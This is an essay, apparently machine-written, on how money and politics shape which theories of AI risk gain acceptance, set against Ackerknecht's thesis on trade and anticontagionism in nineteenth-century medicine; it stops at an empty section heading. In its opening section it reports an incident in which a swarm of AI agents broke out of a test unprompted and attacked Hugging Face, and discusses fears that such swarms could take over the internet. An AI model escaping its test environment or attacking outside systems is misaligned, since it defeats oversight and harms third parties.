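# How commercial and political interests shape which theories of AI risk gain acceptance

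## The competing theories of AI risk and who stands to gain

People who study, build or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about its dangers. Some fear that capable systems will escape human control, others that criminals will use them or that a rival country will get the best ones first. Others believe that deployed systems are already hurting people, and still others think that ordinary institutions can handle the technology. Each view implies different things for governments to forbid, fund or leave alone, and those choices favour some companies, parties, funders and professions over others. How far do commercial and political interests explain why one view gains ground, and how far does the evidence?

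Most of the people who publicly disputed the pace of AI development in September 2026 had money or office at stake. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, while President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen", as AFP and Reuters reported in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on, gave the opposite advice, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026): "Run as fast as you can." Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei was sincere but argued that his proposals "all benefit Anthropic", which was then preparing to sell shares to the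 public. It is harder to say what Jacob Coxon stood to gain. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and left the industry a few days before Amodei's appeal, accusing the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

Karpf's remark comes close to an interest explanation, which claims that people accepted a theory not only because of the evidence but also because it served someone's interest. Such claims are hard to test, though they are easy to make.

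### Five theories

A theory of AI risk is an account of what harm AI may cause, how, and therefore what people should do about it. Most of the money at stake depends on the recommended response.

According to the loss-of-control theory, the main danger is capable AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend and cannot correct. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the theory long before such systems existed. The most prominent recent statement of it comes from inside the industry: *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for alarm. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of its own successors. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, broke out of a test without being asked to and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers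 share code. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He proposes three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each leading company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Yudkowsky wants AI development shut down altogether.

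In the misuse theory, the main danger is people deliberately using AI for attacks, for example with cyber or biological weapons. The journalist Derek Thompson gave a clear version of it in 2026, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor summarise and respond to in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Thompson argues that AI systems develop dangerous abilities that even their developers don't foresee, and that governments may therefore have to stop companies from selling some products. This kind of policy is called nonproliferation. It includes licences for powerful models, export controls on chips, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The misuse theory is often presented alongside the first theory. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, treats both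 dangers as depending on the care that developers take in training, testing and safeguarding their models.

The present-harms theory holds that the main danger of AI is the harm deployed systems already do through discrimination, surveillance, lost work and concentrated power. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, names Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Meredith Whittaker and Joy Buolamwini among its leading figures, and refers readers to the AI Now Institute's report *Artificial Power* (2025) for its outlook. Its advocates want legal accountability, strong regulators and a say for people affected by automated decisions. Many also argue that talk of extinction draws talent, funding and attention away from harms that marginalised people suffer now. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

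Narayanan and Kapoor are the leading proponents of the normal-technology theory, on which AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies, and ordinary institutions can handle it. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) distinguishes inventing AI methods from building products and from the slow process of adopting them. Electric dynamos, for example, brought factories little gain for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign the factories around them. The paper recommends a policy of resilience, which means strengthening society's capacity to absorb harm from any source through measures such as early-warning systems, better software patching, and screening of synthetic DNA orders. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers need not wait for slow adoption, so their case on misuse depends on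 defenders keeping up. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) adds that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks that process has already begun across the industry, so on this point the two theories disagree about something that people can at least partly observe.

In the falling-behind theory, the main danger is that a rival country will lead in AI, so restraint is itself the risk. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens by stating that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance". Ford (2025) explains in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the rival is China and that the plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan told federal agencies to find and repeal regulations that could hinder AI, including environmental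 laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan* (2025). But the theory can support opposing policies. Justen observes that nearly everyone in Washington wants to "beat China", and that people use the phrase to argue both for and against domestic regulation, and both for and against selling advanced chips abroad.

Few people hold only one of these theories. Amodei's September 2026 essay includes the first two, along with a worry about economic disruption and a warning that abstaining from AI could leave it to authoritarian powers.

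### Four places where a theory can gain acceptance

Acceptance means a theory's standing in expert belief, research effort, public opinion, or law and policy. The same theory can do well in one and badly in another.

The American executive branch backs the falling-behind theory. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing his administration to sue states over their AI laws and to withhold funds from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026) note in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the order suited industry lobbyists. Yet five months earlier the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI regulation. Expert opinion is also in tension with the theory. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which panellists give estimates and then revise them after seeing the group's.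 The experts placed "competitive dynamics", the race itself, among the five most severe risks, along with dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Those five include risks from the loss-of-control, misuse and present-harms theories. However, the panellists work on AI risk and governance, and people who think the risks are small are less likely to choose that work.

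The present-harms theory shows a different pattern. Roytburg and Miller collected papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and filtered them by keyword and then with a language model. Of the 6,442 that remained, 45.9 per cent used only the vocabulary of ethics, which is roughly that of present harms, 44.6 per cent used only that of safety, and 9.5 per cent mixed the two. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed inside one camp. By this measure, the two camps are about equal in size and rarely work together. The measure is rough because it leaves out preprints, ignores budgets, and counts as "safety" some work on robustness that has little to do with losing control of AI. It also does not capture political influence, and in Justen's account neither camp holds a position of power in the Trump White House. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*,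 adds that the ethics camp has influence but spends nothing on elections.

Public opinion is the hardest of the four to match to a theory. Gage reports that 56 per cent of voters in a November 2026 exit poll named AI and data centres as a crucial or major factor in their vote, and that voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But people may vote against a data centre because they dislike a company or fear a higher electricity bill, without having a view about which AI risk is the main one. People can also pay attention to a theory without agreeing with it. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complained that safety fears had "completely hijacked" discussion of AI in September 2026, the month Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

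### Who gains and who loses

An interest is whatever a person or group stands to gain or lose, in money, power, status or ideology, if a theory gains acceptance. Company profits are the obvious example, but academic careers can also be at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, called their essay "the most influential thing either of us had ever done"; they renamed their newsletter after it and began turning it into a book. Philanthropies have interests too. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $530 million to work on risks from advanced AI, and would lose credibility if those risks proved imaginary. (Justen, who reports the figure, discloses that the foundation also funds his employer.) Ideology can also influence which theories people favor, even when they have no money at stake. Narayanan and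 Kapoor recall that when California's legislators proposed an AI safety law, some opponents were self-interested companies, while many scholars opposed it because they thought the state was overstepping its legitimate authority.

Under a definition this broad, almost everyone has an interest in some theory. Considering only the proposed remedies, we would expect roughly the following gains and losses.

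| Theory | Who gains if it is accepted | Who loses | Advocates with nothing obvious to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Safety researchers and their funders; outside evaluators; leading companies that already follow the proposed rules | Companies that would have to slow down, the leaders included; chip sellers; developers of open-weight models | Jacob Coxon, who gave up his career in the industry |
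| Misuse | Security agencies; biosecurity and cyberdefence specialists; companies that keep their models closed | Developers and users of open-weight models; researchers who need access to them | Commentators outside the industry, such as Derek Thompson |
| Present harms | Workers and people subject to automated decisions; unions and civil-rights groups; scholars of fairness | Companies that sell or deploy AI; police forces and employers that rely on it | Researchers who studied bias while an AI company paid them, such as Timnit Gebru at Google until 2020 |
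| Normal technology | Companies that want few restrictions; open-weight developers; existing regulators | Safety organisations; companies that raise money on the promise of imminent superintelligence | Scholars who opposed California's bill on grounds of principle |
| Falling behind | Data-centre builders; defence contractors; AI companies that want the states kept from regulating | State legislatures; residents near new data centres; supporters of an international slowdown | Security hawks outside the industry who want chip export controls, at a cost to American chipmakers |

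The people in the last column have no obvious gain from the theory they support, but they may still benefit, since a public resignation brings attention and a commentator needs readers. Even so, every row has at least one such person, and they weaken any claim that only those who gain from a theory support it. Every row also has supporters who stand to gain. That includes the normal-technology theory, although Justen found that nobody was lobbying or holding conferences for it. The theory favors resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out puts no costs on AI companies.

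Warnings about AI risk can both help and hurt the company that issues them. They can attract investors and customers by making its technology seem immensely powerful, and critics have long called them marketing. But the company loses if governments take the danger seriously enough to regulate. Karpf's main complaint is that Anthropic could gain even from regulation, because rules requiring its rivals to adopt the tests and audits it already performs would cost it little and might cost them a good deal. Karpf adds that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

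David Sacks, the investor who served as Trump's adviser on AI, asked why the companies need the government's permission to slow down. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, took this as calling their bluff. Amodei's essay contains a partial answer. He writes that Anthropic is bringing in the evaluators on its own, but that some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support. A company that slows down alone also loses ground to its competitors, so both frightened and cynical executives might wait for a common rule.

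Chipmakers have a similar problem. Talk of an AI race increases demand for their chips, but the hawks who take the race most seriously want to ban some of the sales.

It is too easy to explain a company's claims about AI risk by its interests. If the company warns of catastrophe, a critic can call the warning advertising, and if it reassures the public, the critic can say it fears regulation. Since this kind of explanation would fit either statement, the statement the company made is not evidence for the explanation. In the 2026 elections, AI money went to both sides of the argument over regulation.

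### What a motive can tell us

Showing that a belief spread because it was useful does not show that it is false. Inferring a claim's truth or falsity from its origin is the genetic fallacy. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to make it safe. That account may be right about who benefits from the story, but it leaves open whether such systems are coming. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, write that AI executives' calls for a slowdown may be self-serving, but that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that it would be wrong to dismiss believers in imminent superintelligence as charlatans, partly because many well-informed people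 take the idea seriously.

The source of a claim does matter when the evidence for it is someone's word. A warning's weight as evidence depends on how much likelier the speaker was to give it if the danger is real than if it is not. In an invented example, a reader puts the chance of some danger at 20 per cent, and a disinterested expert would warn of it nine times in ten if it were real and three times in ten if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the reader who hears the warning should raise the estimate to about 43 per cent. If the expert instead profits from alarm and would give the warning eight times in ten even if the danger were not real, the estimate should rise only to about 22 per cent. This second warning adds almost no evidence, but it gives no reason to lower the estimate below 20 per cent, as people who commit the genetic fallacy tend to do. By the same reasoning, a warning that goes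 against the speaker's interests, as Coxon's did, deserves more weight than one that serves them.

Motive matters less when readers can check more of the evidence themselves. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident, so people who read its findings rely less on Amodei's description. But they then have to trust METR. Karpf cites a critic who considers METR too dependent on the AI companies, and he expects that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would end up applying for jobs there.

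### The medical comparison

Historians have argued over a similar problem in nineteenth-century medicine. Contagionists believed epidemic diseases passed from person to person or through goods. Anticontagionists denied this, and many blamed miasma, the bad air that rose from filth and rotting matter. Contagionists favoured quarantine, which was ruinous for merchants because it held up ships, travellers and cargo. Anticontagionists tended to prefer drains, clean water and refuse removal, which property owners and taxpayers had to pay for. The historian Erwin Ackerknecht argued in 1948 that, because the medical evidence was evenly balanced, economic and political loyalties decided who believed in contagion. As with AI, each theory called for a remedy that was costly to a particular group. But scientists have since answered most of the medical question. Cholera does pass between people, mainly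 through contaminated water, so the anticontagionists were wrong about its cause, even though the clean water they promoted helped to stop it. Historians can therefore judge who was right separately from who stood to gain, but nobody can yet do this for most of the dispute over AI.

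## Ackerknecht's thesis on trade, politics and contagion

Erwin Ackerknecht, a German-born physician who held the chair of medical history at the University of Wisconsin, gave his lecture "Anticontagionism between 1821 and 1867" in 1947 and published it the next year. According to *Disease etiology and political ideology* (Stern and Markel, 2009), he asked why anticontagionism flourished among doctors only decades before Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch traced infectious diseases to microbes, and why countries with the same medical knowledge chose such different defences against them.

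Historians differ on when anticontagionism peaked, partly because opinion turned at different times on different diseases. Stern and Markel put the peak almost half a century before Pasteur's and Koch's work of the 1870s and 1880s, and write that most physicians had adopted contagionism by the 1850s. Baldwin, in *Contagion and the State in Europe* (1999), places the peak of the environmental approach around the middle of the century. Several prominent American doctors had rejected contagion for yellow fever by 1807, while European doctors in Egypt mostly changed their minds about plague after the epidemic of 1835. Whichever date is right, doctors gave up contagion without a decisive discovery against it, and many returned to it before Koch isolated the cholera bacillus in 1884.

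When cholera first threatened Europe, around 1830, Russia, Austria and Prussia sealed borders, quarantined travellers and isolated the sick, much as states had long done against plague. Britain came to prefer letting people and goods move while it cleaned up the filth it blamed for the disease, as did France for a time.

### The argument in steps

Ackerknecht argued that in the first half of the nineteenth century, the observations for and against contagion were too evenly balanced for doctors to settle the matter on medical grounds. Doctors and officials still had to take a view when an epidemic approached, so their economic outlook and political loyalties decided which side they took.

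Commercial and political interests could affect which theory of disease gained acceptance because each theory implied a different remedy, quarantine for contagion and drains for its rival. Merchants who expected to lose money from quarantine had a reason to doubt contagion, and so did liberals who disliked letting the state detain people and goods. Officials who cared more about the size of the population and the strength of the army than about private profit had less reason to doubt it.

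The last step links medical theory to who held power. According to Williams (2020), in *Comparing Pandemics (Part Two)*, anticontagionism became the establishment view in Britain and the Netherlands, liberal states where the commercial classes were gaining influence. In authoritarian Prussia and Austria, contagionism and quarantine prevailed. On this account, a country's politics shaped its response to cholera at least as much as the biology of the disease did. Baldwin finds the idea powerful enough to organise a long book around it, but he calls Ackerknecht's own version "little more than a suggestion".

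### What quarantine cost, and to whom

A ship in quarantine earned nothing, but its owner still had to pay for it. In 1807, some years before Ackerknecht's period begins, two doctors described this damage in commercial terms.

The first, Caldwell, in *An Anniversary Oration on the Subject of Quarantines*, told the Philadelphia Medical Society that quarantine had held back the city's commerce for twelve years and that the city had lost its place as a leading American port as a result. He also complained that European ports detained American ships during certain months because Americans had announced that their yellow fever was contagious. Ships from the West Indies, which had the same fever, were not detained, he said, because people there denied that it was contagious. If Caldwell was right, calling the fever contagious hurt a country's trade whether or not the theory was true. Instead of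 quarantine, he wanted crews to wash and air their ships, which would take three days and which he called "not too rigid for commerce to bear".

Caldwell's account of the costs of quarantine seems overstated. Barnes (2021), in *Beating the Dead Horse of Contagionism*, points out that forty-day detentions hardly ever happened in Philadelphia by then, and that Caldwell must have known this because he had sat on the city's Board of Health. Short stops for disinfection, which he presented as a reform, were already common practice. In 1803 he had even persuaded the divided board to enforce both quarantine and public cleanliness, as though both sides were right. According to Barnes, the speech was so violent because Caldwell and his allies associated quarantine with the Old World of kings, priests and superstition. Caldwell traced the forty days to the Bible, and the institution to an Italy under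 "papal tyranny".

In *Mr. Alder, on Contagion and Fever*, the Edinburgh doctor Thomas Alder wrote that the quarantine laws were "better calculated, than all the efforts of Buonaparte, to destroy this nation". He reasoned that Britain kept its rank through commerce and needed the revenue to carry its debt. He thought it had twice as much trade as any other nation, so equally strict rules everywhere would hurt it twice as much. Rivals with smaller debts could better afford the loss and would undersell Britain once peace came. In a second letter, *Dr. Alder, on Contagion and Fever*, he warned that strict enforcement might permanently injure trade and revenue. He admitted that Britain had suffered little so far, partly because it went on trading with many fever-ridden places in spite of the doctrine of contagion.

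After the Napoleonic wars, Mediterranean trade boomed and merchants complained more about quarantine. Others objected that it let officials detain healthy people on suspicion, and critics called it one of the "instruments of despotism", a phrase recorded in the University of Oxford's *Quarantine used to be a normal part of life*. They had a good example in Spain, where yellow fever broke out in Barcelona in 1821, a year after a revolution had brought liberals to power. The French monarchy isolated the country and then invaded it, ending the liberal government. Yet DicoPolHiS's *Barcelona 1821* cautions that France and Spain had been developing measures against yellow fever since the beginning of the century, so the political use of the epidemic does not explain all of them.

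States that favoured quarantine had their own reasons. Epidemics killed soldiers and taxpayers, and a cordon could be set up at once, without the delay and expense of rebuilding a city. Defenders of cordons prided themselves on this realism. Quarantine also brought in money. The *Medico-Chirurgical Review*, an English journal hostile to quarantine, complained in 1846 that health boards in several Italian states were independent of their governments and lived off the fees they charged. It also accused Prince Metternich of obstructing a congress that Britain and France had proposed to reform quarantine rules, though it conceded in a footnote that Austria had already relaxed its own. By then, passengers from Alexandria could reach Paris sooner through Trieste than through Marseilles, where the French still held them in a quarantine station.

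### The evidence as it looked at the time

Ackerknecht's argument fails if the medical evidence clearly favoured one side. The evidence on cholera, the disease that mattered most to him, was mixed. Cholera travelled through countries that had set up cordons against it, and it did not appear to spread by personal contact alone. But as one supporter of quarantine remarked, it also struck some of the cleanest cities hard and spared dirty ones, which was evidence against blaming filth.

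Even a fact that both sides accepted could support either theory. Doctors who treated typhus patients often caught the disease. The German physician Rudolf Virchow observed that the patients might have infected the doctors, or that the same local conditions might have made both ill.

The observations on plague were unusually detailed. In 1844 the French Royal Academy of Medicine appointed a commission of eleven to study the disease and the case for quarantine, and Prus reported its findings in *Rapport a l'Academie Royale de Medécine sur la Peste et les Quarantaines* (1846). The French government, which was already trying to get quarantine relaxed across Europe, helped the commission. Most English readers would have learned of its findings from the *Medico-Chirurgical Review*, which called the principles of quarantine "foolish and most ridiculous" before summarising the report. Even so, both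 the report and the review included a good deal of evidence for contagion.

Much of the case against contagion rested on doctors and nurses who stayed well. During the Cairo epidemic of 1835, Antoine Clot, known in Egypt as Clot-Bey, and his colleagues treated plague patients without precautions, opened thousands of their swellings and dissected more than a hundred bodies. Only one person died among those working this way at Cairo, Alexandria and the nearby medical school, while several doctors who avoided all contact caught the disease and died. In 1841 a military hospital in Cairo took 182 plague cases into its ordinary wards. Six of its 392 medical officers fell ill. After the 1835 epidemic, traders sold the clothes and belongings of more than 50,000 victims in the bazaars, and nobody could point to a resulting case. In 1837 the authorities at Adana, then under Egyptian occupation, put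 a cordon around the infected area and soon found it useless.

There was also positive evidence for the environment. On an estate outside Alexandria, where the owner fed and treated his labourers better than his neighbours did, 12 of 400 labourers died in 1835. Half the labourers in the surrounding villages died, although they breathed the same air and mixed just as freely.

The evidence for contagion was just as striking. A doctor in Cairo calculated that in 1835 only 1 in 400 of the people who shut themselves away caught plague, while it killed about 1 in 3 of the others. Twenty students from the medical school worked in the Cairo hospitals, and nineteen caught plague and died. Doctors also put two healthy young criminals into beds that plague patients had just left. Both men fell ill within days, and one died.

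The commission looked for other explanations, some of them good. People who could afford to shut themselves away also ate better and lived in cleaner houses, so the figure of 1 in 400 might have reflected their wealth. To separate out the effect of wealth, the commission turned to the naval arsenal at Alexandria, where about 6,000 workmen lived much like the rest of the population. The arsenal sent anyone with plague to an outside hospital at once, and the men who had worked beside the sick or touched them did not catch it. About 300 workmen (1 in 20) still fell ill, and the commission attributed these cases to the general state of the air. Clot argued that better food and cleanliness explained all of the difference between this rate and the city's 1 in 3, but the commission thought this went beyond the facts. A contagionist could have added that sending the sick away was itself a form of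 isolation, so contagion would predict the low figure.

Clot replied that the two criminals had been in a plague hospital in a plague-stricken town and might have caught the disease from the air. Nobody could rule that out, because during an epidemic every patient had been exposed to every suspected source of infection. The commissioners wrote that facts suggesting infection from clothes would carry weight only if observers confirmed them far from any outbreak.

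Prus's conclusions therefore fall between the two theories. He found no case that proved beyond dispute that people could catch plague just by touching the sick. But he agreed that the sick gave off something that fouled the air around them and could infect others, especially in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, which many contagionists could have accepted.

We now know why careful observers reported contradictory things. Fleas usually carry plague, mosquitoes carry yellow fever, and contaminated water carries most cholera. A doctor could therefore handle patients all day and stay healthy, while the disease still travelled with ships, rats and people. Both sides' observations were real, but neither side had a theory that fitted all of them.

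### A strong reading and a weak one

Ackerknecht's answer has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading is that interests produced the belief and the medical arguments were mostly justification. Stern and Markel lean this way when they write that Ackerknecht based doctors' views of disease "first and foremost" on socio-economic factors. The weak reading is that the evidence allowed doctors to reasonably go either way, and their interests tipped them. Baldwin's summary, in which social, economic and political factors "tilted the scales", is closer to this. So is Williams, who stresses that nobody had to weigh the science cynically against their profits. People filled real gaps in the evidence with their ideas of how the world ought to work.

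The weak reading depends on the idea that interests influence belief most when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose a merchant begins by giving contagion a 25 per cent chance and an army officer gives it 75 per cent, purely because of what each stands to lose. If the evidence fits both theories equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their estimates unchanged. If the evidence is a hundred times more likely under contagion than under the rival theory, the merchant ends at about 97 per cent and the officer above 99, so their interests make little difference to what they believe.

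This assumes that the merchant and the officer interpret the evidence in the same way, but on the strong reading they might not. The merchant may attribute every nurse's infection to bad air and count every healthy nurse as evidence against contagion, in which case more evidence will not lead the two to agree.

Both readings predict that traders and liberals will tend to be anticontagionists while the evidence is balanced, so finding that they were does not show which reading is right. To decide between them, we would need to see what people did when the evidence shifted and their interests stayed the same, or the reverse. We would also need to judge the evidence without relying on how doctors divided. If we call the evidence balanced only because doctors disagreed, we are using their disagreement as part of its own explanation.

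The two readings are hard to tell apart in the texts of 1807. Alder asked readers to regard him "as an advocate rather than as a judge". He set out the threat to trade in a letter in March but did not write out his main medical argument until November, in *Dr. Alder, on Quarantines, Contagion, and Fever*, which blamed bad air from undrained land, dirty houses and volcanic eruptions in Iceland. This order suggests that he reached his conclusion before he had his reasons. But in the March letter he says that he had long argued in public that bad air caused fevers. If so, he held the medical belief first and may have taken up the commercial argument because he thought it would persuade people.

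People who wanted freer trade could also get it by loosening quarantine, without denying contagion. Charles Maclean, the best-known British campaigner against the doctrine of contagion, wanted it abandoned altogether. The Board of Trade, the government body responsible for commerce, thought the quarantine laws too rigid and tended to moderate them, but it found the doctrine politically safer than Maclean's view, according to *A System Only to Be Defended on the Principle of Positive and Ascertained Necessity*.

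### Ackerknecht's own loyalties

Ackerknecht had personal reasons to find the argument attractive. He was an active Trotskyist in the 1930s, and Marxists expect ideas to follow economic interests. He wrote his medical dissertation at Leipzig on Virchow, who called politics "nothing but medicine on a grand scale" and prescribed unlimited democracy as the remedy for epidemics. After Hitler came to power, Ackerknecht fled to France, where he trained as an ethnologist, and in 1941 he escaped to the United States. Much of his work before the 1947 lecture dealt with medicine in small-scale societies. Williams writes that he found people in these societies held medical beliefs less because they worked than because they fitted their other beliefs, and in the lecture he made much the same claim about European doctors.

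Baldwin thinks Ackerknecht was also following the medical historian Henry Sigerist, who had already distinguished absolutist from liberal styles of public health.

Ackerknecht's politics could have made some parts of his thesis more welcome to him than others. A Marxist might enjoy showing that liberal doctors had believed what suited trade. But Stern and Markel describe a refugee "scarred by totalitarianism" who had also grown cynical about left-wing organisations. Having fled a dictatorship, he had less reason to enjoy showing that the autocracies had been right about contagion.

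## What later historians found

Ackerknecht had sorted doctors into two camps and matched each camp to a kind of government. From the 1970s, historians re-examined the doctors, merchants and parliamentary committees and found a much looser match than he had supposed. Most kept part of his idea, though they disagree about which part.

### Doctors between the camps

Margaret Pelling, in her 1978 book on cholera and fever in England, and Christopher Hamlin, in a series of studies of Victorian public health, objected that few doctors belonged wholly to either camp. Baldwin accepts the criticism and explains how the middle position worked. Doctors drew on three kinds of cause: something that passed from the sick, something in the surroundings, and a weakness in the person who fell ill. A doctor could believe that a disease arose from local filth and then became contagious once it was virulent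 enough, one of the views known as "contingent contagionism". Both camps could also favour moving cholera victims out of their homes, either to keep the contagion from spreading or to let the bad air disperse.

Edward Hayes, a trader born in the Ottoman port of Smyrna, shows how hard it is to assign people to camps. He had lived there for nearly forty-four years when a House of Commons committee questioned him in 1819. *Collectanea Medica*, a medical journal's collection of extracts, printed his answers the next year. Asked whether plague was absolutely contagious, he said "Certainly", but added that it spread widely only when the atmosphere was in the right state. He believed that great heat or great cold destroyed the plague. Hayes would be counted as a contagionist, although he thought every epidemic depended heavily on the air.

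Hamlin also objects to the word "anticontagionism". He told Rafael Mantovani in *Politics, ideology, and medical theory* (2022) that it is "not a theory, it's an opposition to another theory", and people who rejected contagion explained disease in very different ways. Edwin Chadwick, the official who led British sanitary reform, blamed something given off by rotting matter. He used this idea against doctors who thought that hunger, cold and exhaustion made the poor ill, many of whom also believed in contagion. Hamlin thinks the sanitary reformers stressed the problems they could act on politically and neglected the others. If he is right, political loyalties did affect medical theory in Britain, but the important division was between people who blamed filth and people who blamed poverty, and historians who focus on contagion will miss it.

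Baldwin offers a good defence of Ackerknecht. Even if British doctors combined parts of both theories, the government still had to decide whether to detain ships, and its policy relied more on anticontagionist assumptions than continental policy did. This supports Ackerknecht's claim about states but weakens his claim about doctors. If most doctors held mixed views, economic loyalty cannot have decided which side they took, though it may still have decided what they emphasised.

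### Politics inside the evidence

Roger Cooter thought Ackerknecht had given politics too small a role by treating it as separate from the medical evidence. In a 1982 essay, Cooter argued that no one could separate the two so cleanly. Looking back on the essay, Cooter and Stein (2013), in *Anticontagionism and History's Medical Record*, describe medical knowledge and power relations as "mutually constitutive", meaning that each helped make the other.

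*Not From the College, but Through the Public and the Legislature* (Kelly, 2008) gives good support for this. British doctors in the 1820s had no agreed rules about what counted as evidence. The Royal College of Physicians, whose leading members had mostly studied at Oxford or Cambridge, respected ancient authors and told Parliament that it would take considerable evidence to counterbalance the "weight of ages". Doctors who had served in the army or with the East India Company, many of them trained in Scotland, thought that years spent among the sick counted for more. The choice of standard affected the medical answer, because many doctors who had worked in hot countries doubted contagion. It also affected careers, because a rule that favoured experience abroad would raise outsiders above the College.

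So historians can't measure the evidence first and add the interests afterwards. But if knowledge and power always came together, no observation could show that an interest had changed a belief, and the claim that interests matter would be untestable. It is more useful to look for people whose beliefs and interests changed at different times. Cooter himself made a claim about interests that others could check. He wrote that British anticontagionists before about 1830 wanted above all "to challenge the social and cultural impositions of the old order".

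### Did epidemics shape the states?

Baldwin agrees that politics and disease prevention went together, but he asks which caused which. Part of his answer is that cholera came from the east, so Russia, Austria and Prussia had to choose their defences when nobody in Europe knew much about it. By the time it reached Britain and France, officials there had seen cordons fail farther east. A country could therefore end up with a milder policy because it lay farther west. Repeated epidemics could also leave a state with border posts, health officials and a habit of giving orders, and a later historian might mistake these for its political tradition.

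Hamlin points to another source of public health that owed little to ideology. Italian and Iberian towns regulated what their inhabitants had to share long before liberalism, because people living close together needed such rules.

Ackerknecht's account fits least well with the period after scientists found the cause of cholera. If politics had influence because the evidence was balanced, national policies should have converged once the cause was settled. Baldwin finds that they stayed apart and in many respects moved further apart. The alliances changed too. Germany, hardly a liberal state, joined Britain in opposing strict quarantine in the Middle East, while republican France demanded it.

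Other diseases fit Ackerknecht's pattern better. Germany made smallpox vaccination compulsory, while Britain gave up compulsion after widespread protest. To control syphilis, France and Germany regulated prostitutes. Britain did the same for a time, but came to rely on voluntary treatment. The Scandinavian countries, however, required every infected citizen to accept treatment, which is hard to explain by a simple contrast between liberal and authoritarian states. By then, though, doctors broadly agreed about how these diseases spread, so political differences must have affected policy directly, without first changing what doctors believed.

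### Maclean and his patrons

Charles Maclean, the anticontagionist campaigner, is an unusually good test case for these claims. Ackerknecht, Pelling and Cooter each cited him as evidence that radical politics and anticontagionism went together. Merchants also backed him, and one hostile medical writer called them "his retainers". Kelly checked what Maclean believed and when.

Maclean went to India in the late 1780s, served on the East India Company's ships and then practised in Calcutta. He worked out his theory there in the 1790s, drawing most heavily on the Scottish physician John Brown, who traced all disease to changes in a single quality he called excitability. Maclean defined contagion as a specific matter, produced in a sick person, that could give the same disease to someone else. From smallpox and measles he inferred that a contagious disease strikes each person only once and always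 takes the same form. Plague did neither, so he concluded that the atmosphere caused it. (Hayes told the 1819 committee that he had known people catch plague ten times, without seeing this as an objection to contagion.) Maclean's argument was reasonable, but not all contagious diseases behave like smallpox and measles.

These early writings mention quarantine only in passing. In 1802 Maclean asked the French government to pay for a study of contagion. Officials turned him down, saying the project would matter more to countries that traded with the Levant, in the eastern Mediterranean. Maclean agreed that trade was important but replied that advancing science was worthwhile in itself.

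His career then went badly. The governor-general had already expelled him from India over his journalism, and the French detained him for a time as an enemy subject. He returned to a junior post in British army hospitals, and when he left, an official gazette listed him as a deserter. By 1810 he was writing that he expected improvements in medicine to come "not from the College, but through the public and the legislature". He began to court patrons, including the East India Company, whose monopoly he had attacked in 1798 and defended in 1813. He also courted the Levant Company, whose chartered English merchants traded with the Ottoman Empire and so had most to gain from shorter quarantines.

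With the support of the Levant Company, the Duke of Kent and Lord Grenville, Maclean travelled to Turkey in 1815. He entered a plague hospital in Constantinople, caught the disease and survived. His book about the experience dwelt on the cost of quarantine, and on a story that Pope Paul III had invented contagion to keep certain members of the Council of Trent away from a vote. Writers had been telling that story since 1722. His medical theory had barely changed. The Levant Company asked Grenville to present the book to the Prince Regent and request an inquiry.

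Maclean had held his belief for about twenty years before the merchants helped him travel and reach Parliament, so they were not its source. He supplied them with an argument about trade. Kelly thinks he almost certainly calculated this new emphasis, though she allows that his ideas may also have matured. On this evidence, commercial interest helps to explain which anticontagionist Parliament heard and what he talked about, which is much less than Ackerknecht claimed. The dates don't rule out every self-interested motive, because Maclean had wanted a great medical reputation from the start.

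### Two inquiries and an Act

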